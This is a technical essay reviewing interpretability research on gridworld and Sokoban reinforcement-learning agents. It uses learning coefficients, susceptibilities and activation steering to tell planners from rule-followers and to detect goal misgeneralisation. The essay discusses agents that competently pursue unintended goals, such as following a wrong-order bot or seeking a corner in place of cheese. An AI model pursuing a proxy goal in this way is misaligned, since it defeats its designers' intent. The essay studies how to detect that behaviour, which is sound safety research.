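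Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the term using only a system's behaviour and what it can be tuned to do. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Several goals may be consistent with the behaviour in training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if, in a new setting, the model can achieve the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent only with a different goal. The definition explicitly doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

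Goal misgeneralisation differs from ordinary failure because the agent remains capable. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order, and that was trained alongside an expert that always did so. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot skilfully and scored worse than if it had done nothing, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was getting.

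Shah and colleagues also describe a gridworld example similar to that of the mouse. An agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and then tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced boards without monsters and did not make this mistake. Placing the cheese at random has the same effect for the mouse, because it separates two goals that would otherwise coincide.

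The mouse fits the definition most clearly when α = 0, where the network does perfectly in training and then goes to the corner after the cheese has moved. Even there, one might ask whether it can reach the cheese, since it has never needed to move right or down. Shah and colleagues would count it as capable if teaching it took only a small amount of further training compared with training from scratch. The corner-seeking phase with α = 0.6 fits less well. Elliott and colleagues remark that if training had stopped there, the policy would have been misaligned for a designer who wanted the mouse to seek cheese. But an ideal corner-seeking mouse misses the cheese in more than 40 percent of its training episodes, so the designer would notice the problem without looking at unfamiliar boards.

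Elliott and colleagues report that earlier work by Langosco and colleagues gave a bias towards simplicity as the main suspected cause of goal misgeneralisation. That explanation may well be correct, but the main LLC results don't test it directly. The wrong goal has the lower LLC, 126 against 329, but those values come from boards where the cheese is often outside the corner. For a network trained only on corner boards, the LLC on those boards is the one that matters for the posterior. The two policies have equal regret there, so the posterior would favour the one with the lower LLC at any sample size, but the LLC estimates for that comparison vary widely.

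An agent with a wrong goal could be planning or following a set of rules, and the consequences may differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using learned models of its environment and of reward. A better environment model would probably make the agent less prone to capability failures. But if its reward model is biased, a better environment model could make things worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. So even if the LLC could reliably distinguish a corner-seeking agent from a cheese-seeking one, we would still want to know how the agent chooses its moves.

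### Why the open board needs no planning

The gridworld can't be used to answer that question, because a mouse can solve it perfectly just by comparing its position with the cheese's. Elliott and colleagues define the third phase by such comparisons. A policy belongs to the phase if it never moves the mouse up when it is level with or above the cheese, never moves it down when it is level with or below the cheese, and obeys the corresponding conditions for left and right. The cheese can only lie in one of eight directions from the mouse, so a list of eight responses is enough to solve the task.

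The earlier phases follow simpler rules of the same sort. The blind policy uses no information from the board. The corner-seeking policy depends on whether the mouse has reached the top or left wall and whether the cheese is straight above it or straight to its left. The cheese-seeking policy depends on the direction of the cheese in every position. Each phase uses more of the observation than the one before, which could be enough to explain why the LLC rises, even if the agent has no world model at any stage.

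Some of these networks may look ahead, but the LLC estimates provide no evidence that they do, because all three phases are defined by behaviour and nobody has an independent reason to think that any of the networks plans. Between the second phase and the third, the mouse changed where it headed and what information it used to get there. If the board had interior walls, comparing coordinates would no longer be enough. Elliott and colleagues suggest extending the experiment to mazes, but their aim would be to see whether the LLC can detect changes in how an agent performs on boards outside its training.

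## Does the agent use one routine or several?

The LLC gives one number for a whole network, so it can't show how the network divides its work. In a May 2026 follow-up, Elliott and colleagues therefore measured the mouse's network one layer at a time and examined how each layer responds to different starting positions. They suggest that a network that has just begun to seek cheese everywhere uses a simpler routine for some positions than for others. Some checks support this reading and others conflict with it.

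### The complexity of one part

The measurement for single layers comes from Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. With everything outside a component C held fixed, let V_C(ε) be the volume of settings of C whose loss is within ε of the trained loss. The refined LLC is

λ_C = −lim log₂ [V_C(ε/2) / V_C(ε)],

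where ε goes to zero. If it is 3, halving the tolerated error leaves one eighth of the volume. One can also compute the loss on a chosen kind of data, to find out how precisely those data constrain the component.

The refined LLCs of the parts needn't add up to the LLC of the whole. For example, if the loss is w₁²w₂² and both parameters are at zero, changing either one alone leaves the loss at zero. Each parameter therefore has a refined LLC of 0, although the LLC of the pair is 1/2. So measuring one part at a time can miss constraints that appear only when several parts change together.

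Wang and colleagues applied the method to the small language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. The model has 16 attention heads, which pass information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Wang and colleagues sorted the heads into types with separate tests, then grouped them by how their refined LLCs changed over training, and the two groupings matched. In the second layer, the heads that finished with low values tended to follow simple procedures, such as matching brackets or applying the induction rule, while those that finished with high values had memorised many common phrases.

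A general rule is fairly similar to a planner, and a stored list to a heuristic bundle, so this precedent is encouraging. But the heads' behaviour also distinguishes them, because removing different heads harms different predictions. Wang and colleagues add that they could not have grouped the heads confidently from their final values alone, and that they trust the order of the estimates more than the estimates themselves.

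Measuring refined LLCs on different data sometimes revealed differences that a single value didn't. The two induction heads had nearly identical refined LLCs at the end of training, but one head's was clearly higher when measured on code. Removing that head most harmed the model's predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which is consistent with the head having specialised in code.

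### Layer by layer in the gridworld

Elliott and colleagues divided the mouse's network into six components: three convolutional blocks that process the image of the board, then two feedforward layers, and a final layer that scores the four moves.

In the blind phase, the last two components had most of the complexity, which makes sense because the blind policy doesn't depend on what the convolutional blocks detect. The blocks' refined LLCs rose sharply when corner-seeking began and were the largest from then on. Every component's refined LLC peaked as cheese-seeking began.

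This is a good check on the method, since the complexity appeared in the part of the network that had to start working. But it isn't evidence about planning, because both a planner and a set of rules would need to find the mouse and the cheese in the image.

### How a component responds to a starting position

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced susceptibilities to study which data a model component responds to. In a language model, the method could separate induction heads from heads that predict common phrases. Elliott and colleagues adapted the definition to regret.

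Suppose we raise the probability of one starting state s by a small amount h. If G_s is the regret of episodes that start in s, the total regret G becomes G + h(G_s − G). This changes the posterior, and with it the average of any quantity that depends on the parameters. Here the quantity is e_C, the excess regret when only the component C moves from its trained values. The susceptibility is the rate at which its average changes with h, divided by nβ, and it works out to a negative covariance:

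χ_C(s) = −Cov(e_C, G_s − G).

The covariance comes from the original posterior, so we don't need to retrain the network or draw new samples for each starting state. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) traces this kind of identity to linear response theory in physics, where a system's spontaneous fluctuations predict how it will respond to a small push.

A toy agent with two parameters shows what the sign means. Half of its episodes start in states of type A, where the regret is a², and the other half in states of type B, where it is b². The total regret is

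G = ½a² + ½b².

Write N for nβ. Under the posterior, a and b vary independently around zero, each with variance 1/N. When only a moves, the excess regret is ½a². More weight on A changes the regret in the direction a² − G = ½a² − ½b², so the susceptibility of a is

−Cov(½a², ½a² − ½b²) = −¼ Var(a²) = −1/(2N²).

More weight on A makes the regret steeper in a, so the posterior concentrates closer to a = 0 and the average of ½a² falls. More weight on B has the opposite effect and gives +1/(2N²).

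In this example, the parameter has a negative susceptibility to the states that depend on it. Baker and colleagues interpret the sign similarly for language models, after subtracting each component's average. A negative value suggests that the component helps to predict a word, and a positive value that it hinders the prediction.

### When a susceptibility is a change in complexity

Elliott and colleagues instead take a positive susceptibility to mean that more weight on a state raises the component's complexity, and a negative one to mean that more weight lowers it. They argue that nβ times the average of e_C approximates the refined LLC, so the change in that average should approximate the change in complexity.

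They qualify this in an appendix. The exact refined LLC is a rational number that depends on the type of minimum, so it can't change gradually as the weight on a state changes. An effective version at a finite nβ can, and they state that the susceptibility matches its rate of change to leading order. This reading also requires the trained parameters to remain a minimum after the states are reweighted, which holds for a policy that is optimal from every starting state but is not guaranteed for a blind or corner-seeking mouse.

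The toy agent satisfies the second condition but still doesn't fit the reading. After the weight on A increases by h, the regret from a alone is ½(1 + h)a² and the variance of a is 1/(N(1 + h)). The factors of 1 + h cancel, so N times the average regret is 1/2 both before and after the increase. The refined LLC therefore doesn't change, although the susceptibility is negative.

The two differ because the susceptibility keeps the old formula ½a² as the posterior shifts, while the refined LLC uses the new regret in both the formula and the posterior. Elliott and colleagues include the missing term in their general formula but treat it as negligible at large nβ. In the toy example, it is equal in size to the covariance and opposite in sign.

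With the sampler settings from the gridworld, the effective complexity even moves in the wrong direction. The pull towards the trained solution lowers the estimate for a from 1/2 to about 0.42. If every episode were of type A, the regret would be steeper, so the pull would matter less and the estimate would rise to about 0.45.

The susceptibility is still meaningful, because it shows which starting states the agent handles worse under the same parameter changes that damage a component. We can use it to group states without deciding whether any group involves more complexity. But its sign alone doesn't show that one routine is simpler than another.

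### Two clusters of starting positions

Each starting state has six susceptibilities, one per component. Elliott and colleagues plotted all 14,520 states at several points in training and coloured them by the mouse's position relative to the cheese.

In the blind phase, the states that stood out were those where the mouse starts below the cheese, to its right, or both. Elliott and colleagues describe this as a latent geometric "understanding" of the environment, since the policy doesn't yet depend on the board. But the task alone seems enough to explain the pattern, even if the network had no information about the cheese. From those states, a mouse that moves up and left sometimes reaches the cheese, so changing the policy's parameters affects the return. From most other states, the mouse gets no return either way.

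The same states dominated in the corner-seeking phase. When cheese-seeking began, the states from the other five directions formed a second cluster with large positive susceptibilities, while those of the original group stayed closer to zero or were negative. By then the policy was about equally good from every direction, so differences in performance no longer explained the split.

Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network contains something like a branch, though not a literal one, in that some weights may matter much more for some classes of state than for others. When the cheese was up and to the left, the corner-seeking policy was already optimal, so the network may have kept a fairly simple routine for those states. For the other states, it had to develop something new and more complex.

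In runs where the cheese is often in the corner, the clusters may have another cause. With α = 0.6, the original group of states makes up 57.5 percent of training episodes, about twice its share under random placement. The posterior penalizes parameters more for doing badly in common states, so its samples should harm performance less there even if the network uses one routine for everything. Elliott and colleagues report that the clusters in these runs don't appear consistently when they estimate the susceptibilities with random placement, which makes it hard to attribute the clusters to the network alone.

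The way they estimate susceptibilities also affects what a cluster means. For each component they use two sets of samples, one in which only the component varies and one in which the whole network does. Write d for G_s − G. The estimate is

−(average of e_C × d over component samples) + (average of e_C over component samples) × (average of d over full-network samples).

The last factor measures how badly randomly altered versions of the whole network do from state s, compared with their average over all states. If a component has a small refined LLC, this factor can easily dominate.

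Suppose, for example, that type A states depend on 10 parameters and type B states on 30, with quadratic regret as before. If we measure all 40 parameters together, more weight on A gives a susceptibility of +10/N², so the simpler routine has the positive value. If we instead measure a layer that contains 5 parameters of each kind, the first term is zero and the second is −50/N², so the simpler routine has the negative value. Elliott and colleagues' reading of a low cluster as the simpler routine is reasonable in the second case, but it depends on the rest of the network and not on the layer they measure.

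This may also explain why the six susceptibilities carry little more information than one. In most of the plots after the blind phase, a single combination of them accounts for about 90 percent or more of the variation. The second term has this form, because it multiplies one number for the component by one number for the state.

### Removing the states that responded early

Elliott and colleagues tested one prediction by changing the training data. In the blind phase, some states outside the main group also had noticeable susceptibilities and formed thin streaks in the plots. In these states, the cheese is next to the top-left corner and the mouse starts along the wall on the other side of the corner. For example, when the cheese is one cell to the right of the corner, the mouse starts on the left wall. A blind mouse then goes up to the corner and stays there, one step from the cheese.

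The hypothesis was that these states help the network learn to seek cheese in directions where the blind policy earns nothing. Elliott and colleagues removed them from training, about 20 of the 14,520 starting states by their description. As a control, they removed the mirror-image states near the bottom-right corner.

| Training states | Runs | Cheese-seeking by checkpoint 5,000 | Cheese-seeking by the end |
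|---|---|---|---|
| All | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Without the mirror-image states | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| Without the early-responding states | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

Impressively few states make such a large difference, and the susceptibilities helped to find them. The result is also causal, which is rare in this literature. *Patterning* (2026) develops the more general idea of using susceptibilities to choose training data. Elliott and colleagues tried this informally on the cheese-seeking clusters, without clear results.

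But the experiment's result could occur even if the network has no separate routines. A blind mouse beside the cheese needs only one unusual move to get a reward, so these states may be where training first rewards moving right or down. The mirror-image states are a weak control for this explanation, because a blind mouse there walks away from the cheese. A better control would remove other low-susceptibility states in which the mouse often ends up near the cheese.

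### Favoured directions under uniform training

When the cheese is always placed at random, no direction is special. Elliott and colleagues trained 101 networks this way and looked for directions with unusually low susceptibilities in the second feedforward layer. A direction such as "mouse straight to the right of the cheese" counted only if the 99th percentile of its susceptibilities was below the 1st percentile for all the diagonal positions.

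Early in the cheese-seeking phase, 79.2 percent of the networks had one or two such directions. The directions varied from run to run, though those with the mouse starting to the left of the cheese or above it were somewhat more common. Retraining from the same initial weights with different random episodes gave the same favoured direction, so the initial weights seem to be the main factor. Elliott and colleagues compare this to spontaneous symmetry breaking in physics, where a system with no preferred direction settles into a state that has one.

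They could also influence the favoured direction. When all starting states were equally likely, the only favoured direction in about 15 percent of runs was the one with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese. Devoting an extra 20 percent of episodes to such states raised this to 60 of 100 runs, and an extra 30 percent raised it to 77. They measured the susceptibilities with random placement, so the unequal weights in training couldn't directly distort the estimates.

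These runs are better evidence of an internal asymmetry than the runs with the cheese often in the corner, because neither the task nor the measurement is biased toward one direction.

### Steering the activations

Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a network's internal activations to change its behaviour. Elliott and colleagues used it to check the favoured directions without relying on the posterior. They recorded the activations a at some layer, reflected the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse, and recorded the new activations a_M. On the original board they then replaced a with

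a + s(a_M − a)

and looked for the smallest s at which the network's preferred move was no longer towards the cheese. At s = 1 the activations are exactly those of the reflected board, so the mouse should usually have changed its mind before then.

They expected a more specialised routine to resist steering more. In the 79 uniformly trained runs with usable measurements, the favoured directions did need a larger s at the later layers.

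| Layer | Extra s needed in favoured directions | t | Runs with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional block 1 | −0.025 | −2.62 | 37% |
| Convolutional block 2 | +0.009 | 0.89 | 54% |
| Convolutional block 3 | +0.073 | 6.11 | 68% |
| Feedforward layer 1 | +0.080 | 6.79 | 72% |
| Feedforward layer 2 | +0.076 | 6.67 | 76% |

The average difference is modest but hard to attribute to chance. About a quarter of the runs went the other way, even at the second feedforward layer. The effect was more consistent when Elliott and colleagues induced the favoured direction through the training data. Its mean was then 2.27 standard deviations above zero, compared with 0.57 when a single direction emerged by itself.

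As a further check, they compared susceptibility with the regret of the posterior samples in each of the four straight directions. Directions with low susceptibility also had low regret, with rank correlations of 0.77 for uniform training and 0.87 for α = 0.6 early in the cheese-seeking phase. Some of the correlation is built into the formula, because the susceptibility estimate includes the regret of full-network samples from each state, with a positive sign. The steering test doesn't have this problem, so it deserves more weight.

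Steering still doesn't show that there are two routines, because a difference in confidence within a single routine could produce both the steering and susceptibility results. Suppose one routine gives the correct move a lead of 6 over the opposite move when the mouse is to the right of the cheese, but only 4 when it is to the left. If the lead changes steadily as s grows, the mouse on the right changes its move at s = 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6 and the mouse on the left at 0.4. Random damage to the network would also do less harm on the right, which would tend to lower the susceptibility.

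### Findings that don't fit

The clusters and the resistance to steering didn't appear and disappear together, as they should if they have the same cause. In uniformly trained networks, 80 of 101 runs had favoured directions early in the cheese-seeking phase, but only 2 of 97 had them at the end of training. The directions favoured early on were still harder to steer at the end, and the difference had grown from 0.076 to 0.127. Susceptibilities measured at the end were little help in predicting steering at that point, even with a looser criterion.

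Unequal confidence might explain this. If both leads in the example double, to 12 and 8, the steering thresholds remain 0.6 and 0.4. But the network is now so confident in both directions that modest damage rarely changes its moves, and the difference in regret shrinks. This is only a conjecture, but one could test it using the scores the network gives to each move.

Some runs with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 pass through the corner-seeking phase and others skip it, so comparing them can test whether the simpler routine is a remnant of that phase. If it is, the runs that went through the phase should show a larger difference in steering between the directions that corner-seeking already handled and the other directions, but they showed a smaller one.

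| Steering difference | 79 runs with a corner-seeking phase | 25 runs that skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of cheese-seeking | 0.111 | 0.193 |
| At the end of training | 0.176 | 0.297 |

The susceptibilities showed the opposite pattern. At the end of training, runs that had been through the corner-seeking phase had a more distinct cluster for the mouse below and to the right of the cheese. But these runs had begun cheese-seeking later, so their clusters had had less time to fade. At 6,000 steps after each run began cheese-seeking, the two groups no longer differed significantly (p = 0.15), though the distinctness of the cluster still correlated weakly with the length of the corner-seeking phase.

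In the same population, the directions that corner-seeking handles well resisted steering more than the others in nearly every run. The difference was 0.25 in the 41 runs where the susceptibilities had marked those directions as special, and still 0.17 in the other 63. Elliott and colleagues then tried to predict steering resistance in a subset of 64 runs. Direction alone explained 25 percent of the variation at the start of cheese-seeking and 42 percent at the end. Adding the more useful of two susceptibility measures raised this to 28 and 44 percent. So for these networks, the susceptibilities slightly improve on predictions from the training distribution.

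Elliott and colleagues acknowledge these conflicts. They say they can't tell from their data whether the routines really differed and training soon erased the difference, or whether the transition itself had a temporary effect. They also suggest that the asymmetry may have several independent aspects, only some of which affect the susceptibilities. Both are possible, but the original account of an inherited simple routine is hard to maintain without changes.

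### Why complexity falls while behaviour stays fixed

In the first gridworld study, the LLC drifted down after the policy settled. The follow-up measured how far it fell during the cheese-seeking phase and compared this with the Hessian trace, which sums the curvature of the regret over all directions. The table gives the median ratio of the value at the end of the phase to the value at its start.

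| α | LLC, end/start | Runs where it fell | Hessian trace, end/start | Runs where it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 30 of 30 | 0.87 | 16 of 30 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 29 of 30 | 0.77 | 19 of 30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 28 of 28 | 0.43 | 28 of 28 |

The fall in the LLC is large and almost universal. It also fits the fact that the posterior puts more weight on a lower LLC at equal regret, since a network can sometimes reach a lower LLC without changing what it does. For example, the small network described earlier, which outputs w₁w₂²x when the right answer is zero, can move from (w₁, w₂) = (0, 1) through the origin to (1, 0) at zero loss throughout, while its LLC drops from 1/2 to 1/4. This doesn't show whether gradient training follows such paths for the same reason that the posterior favours a lower LLC.

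Elliott and colleagues propose that training gradually removes the branch, so that the network eventually treats all directions alike. In ten runs with α = 0.6, the distance between the two clusters shrank as the LLC fell, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But two quantities that both decline steadily over time will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

We would also expect the overall scale of the susceptibilities to shrink. Each one is built from products of two regrets, so if both regrets fell to 0.36 of their earlier size, the product would fall by a factor of about 7.7. The measured scale fell by a factor of 7.1 on average. The distance between the clusters relative to their spread is more informative, because a change of scale doesn't affect it. This distance also tended to fall, but its correlation with the LLC was much weaker, at 0.54. So some of the apparent merging is probably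 real, but much of it could be a change of scale.

The LLC could also fall without a change of routine if the network becomes more confident. Suppose the network's score for the right move is 4 higher than its score for the only alternative, which makes a wrong move about 2 percent likely. Damage that reduces this gap by 3 raises the chance of a wrong move to 27 percent. If further training widens the gap to 8, the same damage leaves that chance below 1 percent. The undamaged network performs almost as it did before, but the sampler now measures much less excess regret. The largest falls also occur in uniformly trained networks, which never had a corner-seeking routine to remove. Elliott and colleagues attribute the fall in those networks partly to the loss of asymmetry from the initial weights.

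LLC estimates can be just an indirect measure of curvature when the pull towards the trained parameters is much stronger than the loss, because the pull alone then determines how far the samples spread. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a check for this on 144 components of a network. The posterior responses ranked the components almost exactly as a standard measure of curvature did, with correlations above 0.998.

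The gridworld estimates don't seem to be in that regime. In one typical run, the Hessian trace at the start of cheese-seeking was about 14,300. If only curvature and the pull mattered, this would imply an LLC of nearly 36,000, but the estimate was 475. The two ratios in the table were also uncorrelated across runs.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) tested whether the susceptibilities in a language model contain more than the effect of random noise by replacing the posterior with plain Gaussian noise that ignores the loss. The susceptibilities of the model's 32 components then became very similar to one another, so the shape of the loss had been helping to tell them apart. Elliott and colleagues report no such control for the mouse, and it would be useful to run one.

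### Would separate routines be heuristics?

Suppose the branching account is right after all, and the network has one routine for cheese up and to the left and another for all other directions. This looks like a bundle of heuristics, which is all the agent needs on the open board.

However, planners can have direction-specific parts too. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly reverse-engineers a network trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network stores its future moves in channels, each for one direction. For example, high activation at a location in the "up" channel means that a box there will be pushed up. The weights that link the channels encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a learned model of the environment.

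The network uses these links to extend a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goal. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and remove its last few steps, so that an alternative can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking. An experimenter who varied only the starting positions might well find that different parts of such a network responded to different directions, and could mistake a planner for a set of rules.

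A single routine would be no more conclusive, because the mouse could compare coordinates the same way from every starting position. The merging late in training is therefore not a sign that the network has moved from rules to planning.

Changing the starting positions on an open board doesn't test whether the network predicts where its moves would lead, because the layout and the effects of moving stay the same. A network that predicted those effects and one that ignored them could respond to the change in the same way. Elliott and colleagues also define susceptibilities to changes in the reward and in the environment's dynamics, which bear more directly on goals and world models, but they measured only the response to starting positions.

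## What experiment would test for planning or a world model?

A proper test requires researchers to already know how each agent chooses actions. An analyst without that knowledge would measure each agent's geometry and use it to try to sort the planners from the rest. The gridworld mice are unsuitable because nobody has shown that any of them plans. There is evidence that a few other agents plan, and it doesn't depend on the posterior. The best example is an agent that plays Sokoban.

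### Agents that probably plan

In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. Bush and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 250 million moves. Each of its three layers keeps a memory of 32 numbers per square, and the network updates them three times before every move. To count as planning, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

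They first looked for plans by training linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The smallest probes used only the 32 activations for that square and had 160 weights, so they could hardly have computed the plan themselves. These probes still did far better than probes that received the board instead of the activations.

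A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the agent's plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They ran it on 200 levels of each type, made from 25 designs in eight orientations. The table gives the success rates, with those for random vectors of similar size in brackets.

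| Rewritten plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

Random vectors work surprisingly often in some cases, and some work much better than others. But the gap is large enough to make it likely that the network acts on these representations.

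The plans also improve with time. When Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra updates, the probes predicted its later behaviour steadily more accurately. On individual boards, the plans seem to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes drops a route that turns out to be blocked. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mainly of such examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that it forms and follows them. Taufeeque and colleagues found backtracking in a Sokoban network, which makes evaluation more plausible.

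Bush and colleagues tracked when planning appeared by saving the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. At each checkpoint they measured the accuracy of the probes, and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve when given five steps to think. The two were strongly correlated, and the agent began to benefit reliably from thinking time only once its plans were well enough formed. Someone could estimate the LLC at the same checkpoints to see whether it changes when planning appears. But the agent was also getting better at Sokoban during this period, so they would have to separate the effect of planning from that of falling regret.

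Using this agent raises two other difficulties. First, the agent has a memory, but its posterior depends on a formula for the probability of a trajectory that lets each move depend only on the latest observation. Treating the whole history as the observation might solve that. The second difficulty is more serious, because nobody has another Sokoban agent that plays equally well by following rules. Bush and colleagues report further evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

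Other candidates seem weaker. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini et al., 2023) found channels that track the cheese's position and showed that changing them can partly redirect the mouse. This is good evidence that the network represents a goal location, but a network can represent that location without working out a route in advance. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents that look for food in ForageWorld, a simulated arena with predators. These agents may be useful for a later test in a richer environment, but the Sokoban agent is a better place to start because an experimenter can rewrite its plan and watch what it does.

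### Mazes, rewards and dynamics

Baker planned to verify that an agent looks ahead, and then to study its development. This would supply the planners for a test, but he didn't propose a matching group of rule-followers.

Elliott and colleagues suggest moving from open boards to mazes, where planning would be more useful. One could then estimate the LLC on mazes the agent has never seen. They note that an LLC estimate makes sense near any local minimum of the regret being measured, even if the agent was trained on a different mixture of boards. An agent that fails in the new mazes is probably not at such a minimum, so the estimate may mean little, and the failure itself is more informative.

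If an agent succeeds in the new mazes and adding them to the measurement hardly raises its LLC, it probably handles old and new mazes in the same way, whether or not it plans.

The susceptibilities to reward and dynamics (the way the environment responds to actions) that Elliott and colleagues defined but didn't measure may tell us more. For the reward, they replace r(s, a), the reward for action a in state s, with

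r(s, a) + hρ(s, a),

where ρ describes the change and h is small. Apart from a constant, the regret changes by −h times the expected total of ρ. If ρ is 1 for entering the top-left corner and 0 otherwise, this total is just the chance of reaching the corner, discounted for the time it takes. The susceptibility is then the covariance, over the posterior, between this quantity and whatever else one has chosen to observe.

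So one can compute a reward susceptibility for any agent, even one that has no internal representation of reward. Elliott and colleagues make a related point with the formula

expected return = Λᵀ M r, where M = (I − γP)⁻¹.

Here Λ lists the probabilities of the starting states, r lists the rewards, and P gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy. Each entry of M is the expected number of visits to one state after starting from another, with later visits discounted. They suggest measuring the covariance with M itself, which would give the susceptibilities to all rewards and starting states at once and could avoid a lot of guessing about which rewards to try. But M is not a world model inside the network, because it describes where the policy takes the agent, and even an agent that has never predicted anything has an M.

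The dynamics are harder to vary because they affect every step. If each move fails with probability h, a route of ten moves is completed without a failure with probability (1 − h)¹⁰, so the regret is no longer linear in h. Elliott and colleagues also point out that one may not have access to the dynamics. In a simulator, one way to keep the regret linear is to choose the dynamics once per episode, using the altered version with probability h and the usual version otherwise. The regret is then a weighted average of the regrets under the two versions, and the covariance formula applies as it does for starting states.

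A further difficulty concerns what to observe. Elliott and colleagues measured the excess regret from varying one component, and they warn that a change in reward or dynamics will generally move the best parameters, which makes the result hard to interpret as a change in complexity. A toy agent shows how serious this is. Suppose its parameter g encodes where the reward is, its parameter m encodes how far a move carries it, and its regret is

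(g − r)² + (m − d)²,

where r and d are the true values. If r increases by h, the posterior for g moves along with it, and the average of g rises by exactly h. The average of the old excess regret, (g − r)², rises only by h², which a susceptibility ignores. The measurement that Elliott and colleagues used for starting states would therefore show no response from the very parameter that tracks the reward.

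They mention that one could observe activations or action probabilities instead. In the toy agent, the average of g changes with the reward but not the dynamics, while the average of m changes with the dynamics but not the reward. A test of goals and world models should probably use the probabilities of particular moves, because nobody knows in advance which parameters of a real network correspond to g and m.

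### A matched comparison

The following new test combines these ideas, and nobody seems to have run it. Three groups of agents with the same recurrent architecture all learn to solve the same set of maze layouts perfectly. Some maze cells are ice, which carries the agent one cell further than an ordinary move.

The first group trains only on the library, which is meant to make its agents store a response to each layout. The second group also trains on fresh layouts where one short general rule, such as moving towards the cheese and avoiding ice, gives the best route. The third group trains on the library and on fresh layouts that no simple rule solves, so planning should help. The second group's rule must also solve every layout in the library.

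Different training doesn't guarantee different algorithms, so each group needs checking. Agents that store responses should fail on fresh layouts, and agents with the general rule should fail where the rule does. The planners should pass the tests that Bush and colleagues used: probes should predict their future moves, rewriting the plan should change the route, and extra thinking time should help on hard mazes. The first two of these tests need repeating on the library itself, because a network could plan in difficult mazes and use a rule in easy ones. Networks that fail their checks should be excluded before the analyst sees their geometry.

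### How the LLC grows

The first measurement is the LLC of each finished network on growing subsets of the library, from one type of layout up to 40. Measuring the same network on each subset avoids comparing networks trained on different numbers of tasks, which also differ in other ways. As in the invented example, the LLC should rise with each new type if the network stores responses, and stay nearly flat if it plans or follows one general rule.

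The sampler's settings could easily spoil this comparison. If each of k types makes up 1/k of the episodes, a parameter that matters for only one type has only 1/k of the effect on the average regret. When k is large, the sampler's pull towards the trained solution hides this effect.

Take the earlier invented numbers, with 10 parameters for each rule and 200 for the planner, and suppose the regret on a relevant type rises as w² when a parameter moves a distance w. With the localisation strength of 200 from the gridworld studies, each parameter that matters for one type contributes

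½ × A/(A + 100), where A = nβ/k,

to the estimate. The planner's parameters matter for every type, so for them A is just nβ. The table compares a fixed nβ of 1,000 with one that grows in proportion to k.

| Agent and setting | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules, true LLC | 5 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Separate rules, nβ = 1,000 | 4.5 | 25 | 33 | 40 |
| Separate rules, nβ = 1,000k | 4.5 | 45 | 91 | 182 |
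| Planner, true LLC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Planner, nβ = 1,000 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Planner, nβ = 1,000k | 91 | 99 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

With nβ fixed, the estimate for the rules levels off and cannot exceed 50. An analyst might mistake this plateau for evidence that the network had found a general procedure. Increasing nβ with the number of types mostly removes the problem but may make the sampler less stable.

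### Changing the ice and the cheese

The growth of the LLC can't distinguish planners from agents with one general rule, so for the second measurement the analyst changes the ice in one type of layout to carry the agent two cells further instead of one. The analyst calculates how the posterior would shift, then looks at the probabilities of moves in all the other types of layout, where nothing has changed.

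Suppose four types are equally common, and the planner represents the length of a slide by a single parameter m, with a regret of (m − d)² on each type. If the slide length d increases by h in the first type only, the average of m increases by h/4. The planner uses m everywhere, so its choices shift slightly in all four types. If each type instead has its own parameter, the first type's parameter shifts by h and the others don't change.

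A shared rule about ice would also shift the agent's choices everywhere, so the test needs two kinds of layout. In about half of the layouts, a longer slide should open a shortcut, and in the rest it should carry the agent past its turning. An agent that only avoids ice may come to avoid it more or less, but its choices will shift in the same direction in both kinds of layout. A planner's choices should shift towards the ice where a longer slide helps and away from it where it hurts. This is the most specific prediction in the test, because getting both directions right requires something that connects the effect of a move with the layout of the maze.

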